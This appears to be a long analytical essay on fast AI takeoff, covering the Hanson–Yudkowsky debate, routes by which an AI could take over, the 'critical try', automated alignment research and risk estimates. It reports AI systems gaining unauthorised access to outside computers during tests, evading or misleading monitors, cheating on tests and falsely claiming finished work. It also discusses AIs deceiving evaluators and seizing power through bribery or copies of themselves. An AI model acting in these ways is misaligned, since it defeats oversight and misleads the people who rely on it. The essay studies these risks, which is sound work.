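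Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads are larger when a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when competitors can copy one another, depend on one another's products or share technical standards. He thought information leaks were the main reason the first farmers and industrialists didn't displace everyone else as completely as our form of life displaced any others on Earth.

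Yudkowsky answered that a project could escape this dependence by taking over its own supply chain. He thought a country that received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't have used it to conquer the world, because it would have had no chip factories to make more. A machine that could make almost anything, including copies of itself, wouldn't have this limit. He imagined a world with such machines in which several states are racing to make working software copies of human brains. One state succeeds a day before the rest, and its copies think 10,000 times as fast as people, so each hour gives them more than a year of thinking. If they use the first hour to become ten times faster, the second gives them more than eleven years.

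He didn't expect this particular future, and he accepted that the one-day lead would give no special advantage if the first copies ran slowly. The example shows how much his case depends on having everything needed for further progress in one place. Hanson called such hopes of self-sufficiency "dreams of autarky". He argued that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead.

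In *Two draft papers*, a mailing list exchange, Hanson made a similar point about ideas. People share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people have shared. An AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in communicating with itself to outpace the world.

Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff might give one AI more power than everyone else, because AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. Hanson expected this to change as the industry matured, because most technologies begin with many designs and then settle on a few, which lets competitors share standards and build on one another's work.

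By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main disagreement was over how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content, the many particular things it has learned. Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would make it about a million times as effective. He thought this would be far from enough, since the AI would start out less capable than one person and have to overpower billions. Getting from the capability of one person to that of ten billion takes about 33 doublings.

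Today's language models support parts of both positions. They need an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, and different companies build them in broadly similar ways. But a company that has trained a model has much of this content in one system. It can run as many copies as its computers allow and improve them all at once by installing new weights. The researcher Anders Sandberg, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that a small group can't get far ahead in every area because it would have to hire too many specialists. But a company whose AI could do the specialists' work wouldn't need to hire them.

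Yudkowsky and Hanson also discussed how long a project could stay hidden. Yudkowsky said that a takeoff lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. The data centres that large AI projects use now would be hard to hide, though it would be much easier to hide what the AI inside them had learned to do.

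Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, led 45 to 40 in the vote before the debate and lost 33 to 32 in the vote after it, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). The change mostly shows that the audience became less certain, since 20 fewer people chose a side the second time.

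Hanson concluded that one team was quite unlikely to find an innovation that would take it from "tiny" to world domination within a few weeks. This is persuasive, but it doesn't cover a team that starts with a large share of the world's research resources or takes a year to get there. A commenter on the post pointed out that governments can begin with such a share and are better at keeping secrets, and that a four-year lead, like the American lead in nuclear weapons, would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky was still treating locality as a question to investigate in 2013, when the outline of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in *New report* included whether to expect a foom in one project or across the whole economy.

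### Factories, supply lines and experiments

An AI that got far ahead in software would still have to gain control of the physical world, where better thinking doesn't remove the need for materials, machines and tests. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, objected that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and physical capital. He argued that it would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this one of the more convincing arguments against foom.

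An AI might trade with people only until it could take over. In the debate, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that had suddenly gained an unmatchable advantage. He gave its choices invented values of 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. An AI with those values would take over. But Hall's objection is about whether an AI would ever have that option, and Yudkowsky assumed that it did. An AI without the option could trade with people in the meantime, and might spread by becoming useful software that everyone wants to install.

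In the fastest takeover stories, an AI avoids the need for long supply lines by using nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build almost anything from nearby materials. Nobody has built such machines, and developing them would probably take many experiments, even for a superintelligence. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, is a misleading guide to how long this might take. It could play millions of games against itself, each loss used almost no time or resources, and the rules always determined the winner. Physical experiments are slower, and failures use up time and equipment.

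Proponents can argue that an AI that thought quickly and ran many copies of itself could gain this much power without any new physics. It could earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire, persuade, bribe or threaten people to do the physical work. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence, and other people ran the factories for him. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds this kind of takeover more plausible than one by a rapidly self-improving superintelligence, and suggests that even a human-level AI might manage it by distributing copies of itself over the internet.

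This makes the power premise more believable and the speed of takeoff less important to it. Stalin took years, and he started with a senior post in the party and relied on allies whom he later betrayed. An AI could talk to millions of people at once, so it might work much faster, but institutions would still take time to make decisions and people to carry them out. Until it won, the AI would depend on people who could turn against it if they discovered its plans.

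The AI would also have to keep the people it depends on alive until it could replace them. Without workers to run power stations and repair transmission lines, electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and data centres would lose power. One reply is that the AI wouldn't need the whole economy. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and with no people left, a single AI with one chip, one panel and two robots could take its time scavenging more of each and rebuilding industry.

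The scavenging story shows that an AI might survive without an economy of human workers, but it assumes that robots can already repair and build one another from scrap, and that a very capable AI can run on very little hardware. An AI that needed a large data centre would take a grave risk if it killed the people who keep it running. The need for supplies is therefore a strong objection to a takeover within days of reaching superhuman ability in software, but a much weaker objection to one in which the AI gains control of companies, armies and governments while people continue to do the work.

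### Defenders and diminishing returns

Defenders will improve during a takeoff too. When the most advanced AI is ready to attack, other people will have systems as good as its predecessor from some months earlier, which they can use to fix weaknesses in their software and watch for intruders.

Such defences work better when an attacker that fails cannot try again. Suppose they stop 90% of attempts. An AI that can try ten times without consequences has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). If people shut it down after its first failure, its chance is 10%. An AI with copies beyond its developer's reach is closer to the first situation, because shutting down one copy leaves the others free to try again.

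Diminishing returns might also make a lead less useful than its size suggests. Suppose each additional step of planning doubles the computing a task requires. An AI with 64 times as much computing power as its rival can then plan six steps further, which is a large advantage if the rival can plan five steps but a small one if it can plan a hundred. Yudkowsky used evidence from evolution to argue against steeply diminishing returns, noting that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this comparison was far from sufficient.

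If all AIs eventually meet the same hard limit, followers will catch up with the leader, but the leader might act before then. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* describes a supercomputer that improves itself until it hits a limit at 10^25 operations per second, far below what physics might allow. Even this AI might take over every electronic device that can receive transmissions, from cars to satellites, because ordinary operating systems are too poorly protected to keep it out. That outcome is speculative, but diminishing returns protect people only if they stop the AI below the level it needs to overpower everyone else, and nobody knows where that level is.

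### How closely developers follow one another

So far the leading developers have stayed close together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another on public tests, often within months. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have tended to match the best closed models within a few months to a little over a year, depending on the test. If software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer whose software is six months ahead is about 1.7 times as efficient. This is hardly a decisive advantage, and it is roughly what one would expect from Hanson's account of leaks, since researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors can study one another's products.

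The gap during a fast takeoff is harder to estimate. If progress became ten times as fast and followers stayed six months behind, the factor of 1.7 would become 243. But if their lag is due to the research they still have to do, and their own AI also does that research ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about 18 days and the factor would still be 1.7. The actual factor would probably be somewhere in between, because followers would have slower AI researchers as a result of being behind, and some delays, such as waiting for new data centres, wouldn't shrink much. We can't tell from today's gaps which effect would be larger, because no developer has yet automated most of its research.

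Public comparisons also include only the models that companies let others use. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra before the public did, and a company whose AI was speeding up its research might keep its best model private for much longer. Competitors would then have less to copy and might not know how far behind they were. Tests with a maximum score can also hide a gap, since two models may both get nearly everything right even when one is far more capable.

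Open models make it harder for one company to monopolise a capability, but they don't distribute computing power. Someone who downloads a model as good as the leader's can run only as many copies as their hardware allows, while a large developer could run millions. An estimate of the gap between developers should therefore include how much computing power they have and how fast they can add more, as well as how good their models are.

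### A group of AIs could have the advantage

People could lose control even if no AI got far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he was overlooking a weakness in his position, because it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't outrun humanity. AIs might exchange improvements, but nobody could install them in a human brain. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he compared people to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. AIs that didn't care about people could agree to divide up what people own.

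Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that they would threaten those institutions if they broke the rules to exterminate people. He also questioned the assumption that AIs would be completely selfish unless they were specially designed to be friendly.

His argument about institutions has some force if the AIs are very different from one another and each has to worry about being the next victim. But human societies have often protected some people's property while taking land from others, and their legal systems survived. A group of AIs could likewise protect one another's property while taking from humans, particularly if humans were too weak to resist. The AIs could cooperate more easily if they were copies of one model, or if similar training had given them similar aims.

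In that case the AIs would have a decisive advantage as a group, although none would have one alone. This version of the power premise avoids most of Hanson's objections about locality, but it assumes the AIs are willing and able to act together against people. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, since people could hand over the economy and the armed forces to AI over several decades and then find that they couldn't take them back.

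## Must the alignment work be finished before takeoff begins?

If a fast takeoff could give an AI with bad aims control of the world, somebody has to align it. The timing premise is that it would be too late to start once researchers have the actual system, even though the work might go better then. The tractability premise is that earlier work would help. It is harder to hold both premises than it looks, because the less researchers can learn about powerful systems from weak ones, the stronger the case for the timing premise, but the less useful research is while only weak systems exist.

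### The single critical try

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can rely on trial and error with an AI capable of killing everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but someone will eventually run a system that could take over if it had the wrong goals. He calls this the "first critical try", and if the alignment methods fail on it, nobody will be left to improve them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is insoluble. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He also thinks they would find those ideas themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. He would accept a general AI that could do something decisive for the world's safety and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard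 is far below proof, so Goertzel's doubts about proofs don't count against it.

One reason to expect the first critical try to go badly is that some problems don't arise in weaker systems. A defender of this argument gives the example of steam pumps, which stand still, so the people who improved them in the eighteenth century had no need for brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and reportedly drove it into a wall. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers, which it can do only once it is capable enough to understand its situation. If deception appears at about the typical time for such problems, roughly half of them will first appear when the system may already be deceiving its developers.

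The AI may also be able to tell a test from a real opportunity to seize power. If it had hidden aims, it could behave well in tests and act on those aims only when the opportunity was real, so testing might not reveal them. Developers can stage fake opportunities and see whether the AI takes them, but eventually they would have to fool a system that is better than they are at spotting fakes.

These arguments rely on the goals premise. An AI that isn't hiding anything has no reason to behave differently when the opportunity is real, so tests of its behaviour are much better evidence. One critic of MIRI points out that people often use things in conditions where they haven't tested them. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that the first critical try will probably fail, one has to explain which difference between the test and the real situation will cause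 the failure. Deception is a good answer, but higher stakes alone only make a failure worse, not more likely.

### Errors that compound

Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), criticised the Singularity Institute for concentrating on a perfect theory of friendly AI. They expected somebody with a messier design to build general AI first, and wanted researchers to also work on imperfect safety measures, even ones with only a moderate chance of success. Yudkowsky's reply that year gave another reason for getting the goals right beforehand. He argued that such a measure might have no chance at all, because small risks add up when an AI modifies itself again and again.

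Suppose that each modification has a chance e of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of all the others. After N modifications, the chance that the original goals have survived is

P(goals survive) = (1 − e)^N

Yudkowsky imagined a billion modifications, which gives the following results.

| Chance of corruption per modification | Chance that the goals survive a billion modifications |
|---|---|
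| 1 in a million (10^-6) | practically zero (less than 1 in 10^434) |
| 1 in 100 million (10^-8) | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion (10^-10) | 90% |
| 1 in a trillion (10^-12) | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky exaggerated when he said that any independent chance of failure would add up to about 1, as the last two rows show, but he is right that the required reliability is extraordinary. Developers couldn't establish it by testing, because they would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of corruption was below one in a billion. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to remove the independent risk altogether. He thought an AI might be able to reason exactly about each change to its own code before making it, because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment.

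The calculation has several assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. It assumes that nobody repairs any errors. If the AI or its developers catch and reverse a fraction c of them, the formula becomes

P(goals survive) = (1 − e(1 − c))^N

If e is one in a million, the chance of survival is practically zero. Repairing 99% of errors raises it to only 0.005%. Repairing 99.9% reduces the effective error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance of survival to 37%, and repairing 99.99% raises it to 90%. Error correction can therefore save a system that would otherwise almost certainly fail, but only if it is extremely reliable.

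An AI would have a reason to do the repairs itself because, as Bostrom pointed out, it has an interest in keeping its present goals. But it would have to catch each error before the change took effect, because afterwards it would have new goals and the same interest in protecting them.

The formula also assumes that e stays the same, but an AI that improves might become better at checking its own changes. Suppose the first modification has a 1% chance of corrupting its goals and each later one is 10% less risky than the one before. The risks then add up to about 10%, so the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving any number of modifications. The result also changes if the risks aren't independent. A billion modifications that rely on the same method of checking may all be safe if the method is sound, or all go wrong if it is faulty.

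Finally, a billion changes is plausible for an AI that edits its own code line by line, but today's developers improve AI mainly by training new models. There might be only 20 generations between human level and superintelligence. A 1% risk of failure per generation would then leave an 82% chance of success, and a 5% risk would leave 36%. These targets are much less daunting. But training changes billions of weights at once in ways that nobody can follow in detail, so it leaves little room for the exact reasoning Yudkowsky had in mind.

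In the discussion below Fox and Sotala's post, a commenter who worked in cryptography research supported Yudkowsky but recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Since proofs can be wrong, another commenter recommended several layers of protection. For example, developers could add triggers that shut the AI down if it did something it should never do. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but still 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both.

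Yudkowsky accepted such triggers as a fallback. He thought developers should abandon the whole design after an alarm, and he expected reckless ones to patch the problem and declare the AI back on track. Abandoning the design seems too strict as a general rule, because engineers often learn why something failed and fix it properly. But it is good advice for an AI that might be hiding its aims, since a patch could remove the symptom and leave the aims unchanged.

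### Goertzel's case for experiments

Goertzel thought researchers had to build AI systems to learn how to make them safe. In his essay for IEET, he proposed starting with artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video game characters, robot butlers and the like. Researchers would study the ethics and intelligence of these systems and develop a theory from what they found. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and prevent disasters.

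Ben Goertzel thought one of his own designs, GOLEM, was a possible route to a provably safe AI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He also expected people to pass on their values to an AI mostly by interacting with it in everyday life, and nobody can give a mathematical guarantee about that process.

As Goertzel recognised, people who expect a sudden hard takeoff can't accept his programme, because an early system might improve itself and destroy everyone during the experiment. Companies have run general-purpose language models for years, with many millions of users, and so far none has taken off. Researchers have studied these models much as he hoped. Experiments on insecure code and on cheating in training, for example, showed how models generalise from bad examples and suggested ways to prevent it, which nobody could have worked out from theory alone in 2010.

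In the last part of his programme, Goertzel wanted humanity to have a solid theory before deciding whether to go further, but companies are working towards self-improving AI without one. Conitzer complains that people don't even have a coherent way to think about what self-improvement would lead to. Goertzel's record therefore supports the claim that research on early systems can produce useful results more than it supports his confidence that people would use those results before taking the next step.

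### Does gradual progress remove the critical try?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* set off a new dispute about this in 2025. In *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Collier called the book significantly less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and complained about premises they didn't fully explain. She also objected to the role of foom in their argument. She later agreed that she had overstated this role, but still thought the book's scenario makes sense only if the first general AI is radically different from the systems before it.

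Defenders of the book replied that its argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability ("foom"). The critical try comes when somebody first runs an AI able to take over, whether progress is fast or slow. Developers might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one that could succeed. Yudkowsky compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up, there will be a day when it is first strong enough to burn the city down, and its keepers will have practised only with it when it was smaller. In this comparison, having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either.

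Some critics deny that takeoff will begin on any particular day. They expect many AI systems to take on more responsibility gradually, much as genetically enhanced people might come to hold more important jobs if each generation were slightly more capable than the last. On this view, no single release would have to be perfect, because developers could find its faults in use and correct them in the next version, as they did with early chatbots that insulted or threatened their users. This is a reasonable description of how the industry has worked so far. However, developers can correct faults only while they remain in control, so there would still be a last chance to get alignment right, and a gradual transfer of power could pass it without anyone noticing.

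A better objection distinguishes the capability level at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could. If AIs start wanting to take over long before they can, researchers have time to notice, try remedies and see which work. If the desire appears only long after AIs surpass people at everything, researchers will have had highly capable, well-behaved AIs to help them. The dangerous case is when the two levels are close together. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that they will be, but a fast takeoff makes AI more likely to pass both within a short time.

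Several years with AIs at about human level would also make it obvious to everyone, including governments and the companies' own staff, that AI was extremely important. Researchers could study real examples of misalignment, get the AIs to do alignment research, and use them to guard against more capable systems. One critic thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's position doubted that it would matter much, because all the ways it might save us seemed far-fetched and likely to fail for the same reasons.

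Yudkowsky illustrated his pessimism with rough numbers. He supposed that two dozen things change when AIs become able to take over. Developers have already seen early signs of twelve, and they correctly guess six more and study them in advance. The other six surprise them, causing a third of their safety measures to fail. He concluded that everyone would die in this scenario. One reader objected that it should be enough for two-thirds of the measures to work.

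Each could be right, depending on how the measures are combined. Suppose there are six measures, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. If all six have to work, the chance of success is only 9%. If any one is enough, as when each is a separate monitor that can shut the AI down, the chance is 99.9%. Real safety measures are probably somewhere in between, and they are unlikely to be fully independent. Even so, researchers can design them in advance to back one another up, which could greatly raise the chance of success.

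Gradual progress thus doesn't remove the critical try, but it could make people much better prepared for it. This matters less to the argument that alignment must come first than it seems to, because F is the chance of a good outcome *if takeoff is fast*, and a fast takeoff by definition doesn't include several years with AIs at human level. The critics have given good reasons to think that S, the chance of a good outcome in a slow takeoff, is a good deal higher. They have given less reason to raise estimates of F, except for takeoffs that last many months and leave some time to use the new AIs.

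### How soon do developers notice failures?

Learning by trial and error works only if people notice the errors. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in four incidents during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up, they did. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 records of such tests. The search missed the earliest incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for outside investigators. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

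The first failure therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. The company's first explanation was also too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on with their task. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had thought to test a model on an exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

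The company did make progress once it knew what to look for. In a simulated version of the most worrying incident, the model responsible took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. The later models were also less prone to biased reasoning, and the company found some evidence that additional alignment training was the cause. This supports the tractability premise, although a rate of 30% is still alarming. The company is cautious about the comparison because the later models' outputs correctly described the situation as simulated in every case.

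These models didn't hide what they had done or pursue any goal beyond their assigned task. A system trying to avoid detection would presumably be harder to catch. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead it. Other monitors would have blocked the incident.

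A seven-month delay in detecting a fault is tolerable at the present pace. If AI research were going ten times as fast, those seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at today's rate, and several generations of more capable models might inherit the fault before anyone knew about it. AI could speed up detection too, and the company used Claude to review 9.2 million of the records. But faster searching doesn't help if nobody knows what to look for, and the developers' main problem before release was that they hadn't imagined this kind of failure.

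### Can AI do the alignment work later?

Many people at AI companies hope to hand alignment research over to AI. If this works, the timing premise is much weaker, because most of the work could wait until AIs can do it. Anthropic has been testing the idea, and its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help to align themselves. In a project in spring 2026, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

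In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and making things up. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several tests, and the copies shared what they had learned. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

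The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, a model that goes from 40% to 91% on a test of honesty has closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, since 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, multiplying the n scores together and taking the nth root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also kept one test for each kind of misbehaviour hidden from the AI, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

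The AI found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the top-ranked method for each also improved the model's score on the hidden test. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to come up with methods for seven of the ten. The AI beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour.

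Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair to the people. They couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the AI tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour and the researchers reported the best. The methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but these changes were too small for the check on general abilities to detect. A more basic limitation is that a very capable AI was correcting much weaker ones, which is the opposite of what a takeoff would require.

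The researchers started on the harder problem by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, after all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and it was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

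A monitor caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these involved retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some cases the AI disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The human researchers note that their AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not apply to AIs that try harder.

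All this work had the great advantage that a test could show whether a method had succeeded. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important alignment work has no such test. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. They think this plan could produce a convincing report that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage the research.

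Developers can't release a powerful AI to find out whether it would do something terrible. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They can't check these judgements against known answers, and people are often bad at making them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory had undermined it. Science usually recovers from such mistakes, but developers who wrongly approved a dangerous AI might not be able to correct theirs.

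Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AIs to be especially hard to catch. Training rewards an AI for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they could produce more research than people can read. Current models already show signs of trouble on hard tasks. When developers gave them impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

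Shared blind spots matter most when somebody combines the results of several tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI has a 50% chance of having hidden bad aims, and that it passes five tests. A safe AI always passes each test, and a dangerous one passes each 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous AI would pass all five with probability 0.2^5, or 0.00032, and the chance that this AI is dangerous falls to about 1 in 3,000. But if an AI that can fool one test can fool them all, the other four add no information, and the chance is still 1 in 6. Wrongly assuming independence would then understate the risk by a factor of about 500, even if every individual result were correct.

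Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing problems with measurable answers, so the two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that AI can already do a useful part of alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why this part may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues haven't measured how often AI systems doing this research would make undetected errors in judging safety, and the rate could be manageable. But errors would carry over from one generation to the next. If each of ten generations has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of getting through all ten without such an error is about 60%.

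A short takeoff would make it harder to check the alignment work. Suppose AI can do 80% of alignment research a hundred times as fast as people, but the remaining 20% consists of judgements that people still have to make at their usual speed. A project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208, of the time it used to, so research goes about 4.8 times as fast. A one-year takeoff would leave time for nearly five years of alignment work at today's pace, and a two-month takeoff would leave time for less than ten months of it. AI capability might improve much faster than this, because it is easier to measure. People could let the AIs make the judgements too, but then they would have to trust the AIs' judgement.

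Conitzer thinks that completely automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all further alignment work and then step aside, building that AI is the last such work they do, and the whole system is either aligned at that point or it isn't. He allows a possible exception if the AI could simulate people faithfully enough to keep consulting them, but nobody can do this now. He considers automated alignment better than nothing if self-improvement is going ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

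His argument applies to a complete handover. People who keep checking the AI's work can still correct it, as long as they understand it and have time. But he argues that under any version of the plan, the first AIs to take over alignment research must already be trustworthy enough for the job, and people must already be able to tell whether they are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest working towards this by studying how training on tasks people can check affects an AI's performance on tasks they can't, and by breaking difficult judgements into parts that are easier to check. Researchers can do both with the models they have now. The timing premise is therefore more convincing for this preparatory work than for alignment research as a whole.

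How much of the rest to postpone depends on how likely AI is to do it in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than a hundred times as much work on a problem as people could do now, which would make today's efforts almost irrelevant, and a 50% chance that it will do nothing useful. Working on the problem now is then worth about half as much as it would be if no help were coming. If the chance of help is 90%, working on it now is worth about a tenth as much. This can justify leaving some problems for later, but not the problem of making AI's help reliable, because people can't count on the later work unless they solve that problem first.

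## How near to certain can catastrophe be when each step is uncertain?

Somebody can find every step of an argument convincing and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion, because small doubts add up. The argument about fast takeoff has at least five steps between today and catastrophe:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. The AI has aims that would be disastrous for people if it achieved them.
3. Nobody discovers this and corrects it in time.
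4. The AI gains a decisive advantage.
5. It uses that advantage in a way that permanently ends human control.

### Multiplying along the chain

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.9^5, or about 59%. For an overall chance of 95%, each step would need a chance of about 99%.

| Chance at each step | Four steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
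|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% | 90% |

When the doubts about each step are small, we can add them, so five steps with a 1% doubt each leave a total doubt of about 5%. Somebody who is 95% sure of catastrophe can have only about five percentage points of doubt across the whole chain. Hanson's reasons for thinking that no single project will outpace the rest of the world could easily justify that much doubt by themselves.

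The claim that catastrophe is nearly certain *if takeoff is fast* is easier to defend, because it assumes the first step. But if each of the four remaining steps has a probability of 90%, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. The other 34% is an upper limit on F, the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff, because things could also go badly in a way that isn't on the list. For this argument to bring F down to 2%, each of the four steps would need a probability of about 99.5%.

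### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the steps in such a chain. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

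| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
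| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the result most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he is much less sure that it will be very hard to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. Developers will be looking out for deception, and he thinks ordinary testing will reveal many other problems. He also sees a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the complete disempowerment of humanity, and people might bring the problem under control before it went that far.

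Modest changes are enough to reach his revised estimate of more than 10%. For example, raising both 40% figures to 60% gives 11.6%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the position in its title, and a range this wide is a good reason for governments not to rely on the 5%. It is a weaker reason to ignore the structure of the calculation, which shows which disagreements matter most.

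Carlsmith thinks his basic argument doesn't require a sudden or concentrated takeoff. He says he focuses less than other writers on a very rapid rise in capabilities, recursive self-improvement and one actor dominating the world. But he thinks a faster rise would leave less time to learn from failures and could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability.

Adapting Carlsmith's chain shows how much a fast takeoff would change. If one is under way, the first two premises are certainly true. If its speed also makes people so helpless that the last three premises deserve 95% each, and the premise about alignment stays at 40%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.95^3, or 34%. But Carlsmith's 40% allows for decades of progress on alignment, and the argument for prior work is about what happens without that progress. Raising the 40% to 90% brings the total to 77%. These changes are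 illustrative and not Carlsmith's own. They are generous to the argument but still leave F as high as 23%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long list of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

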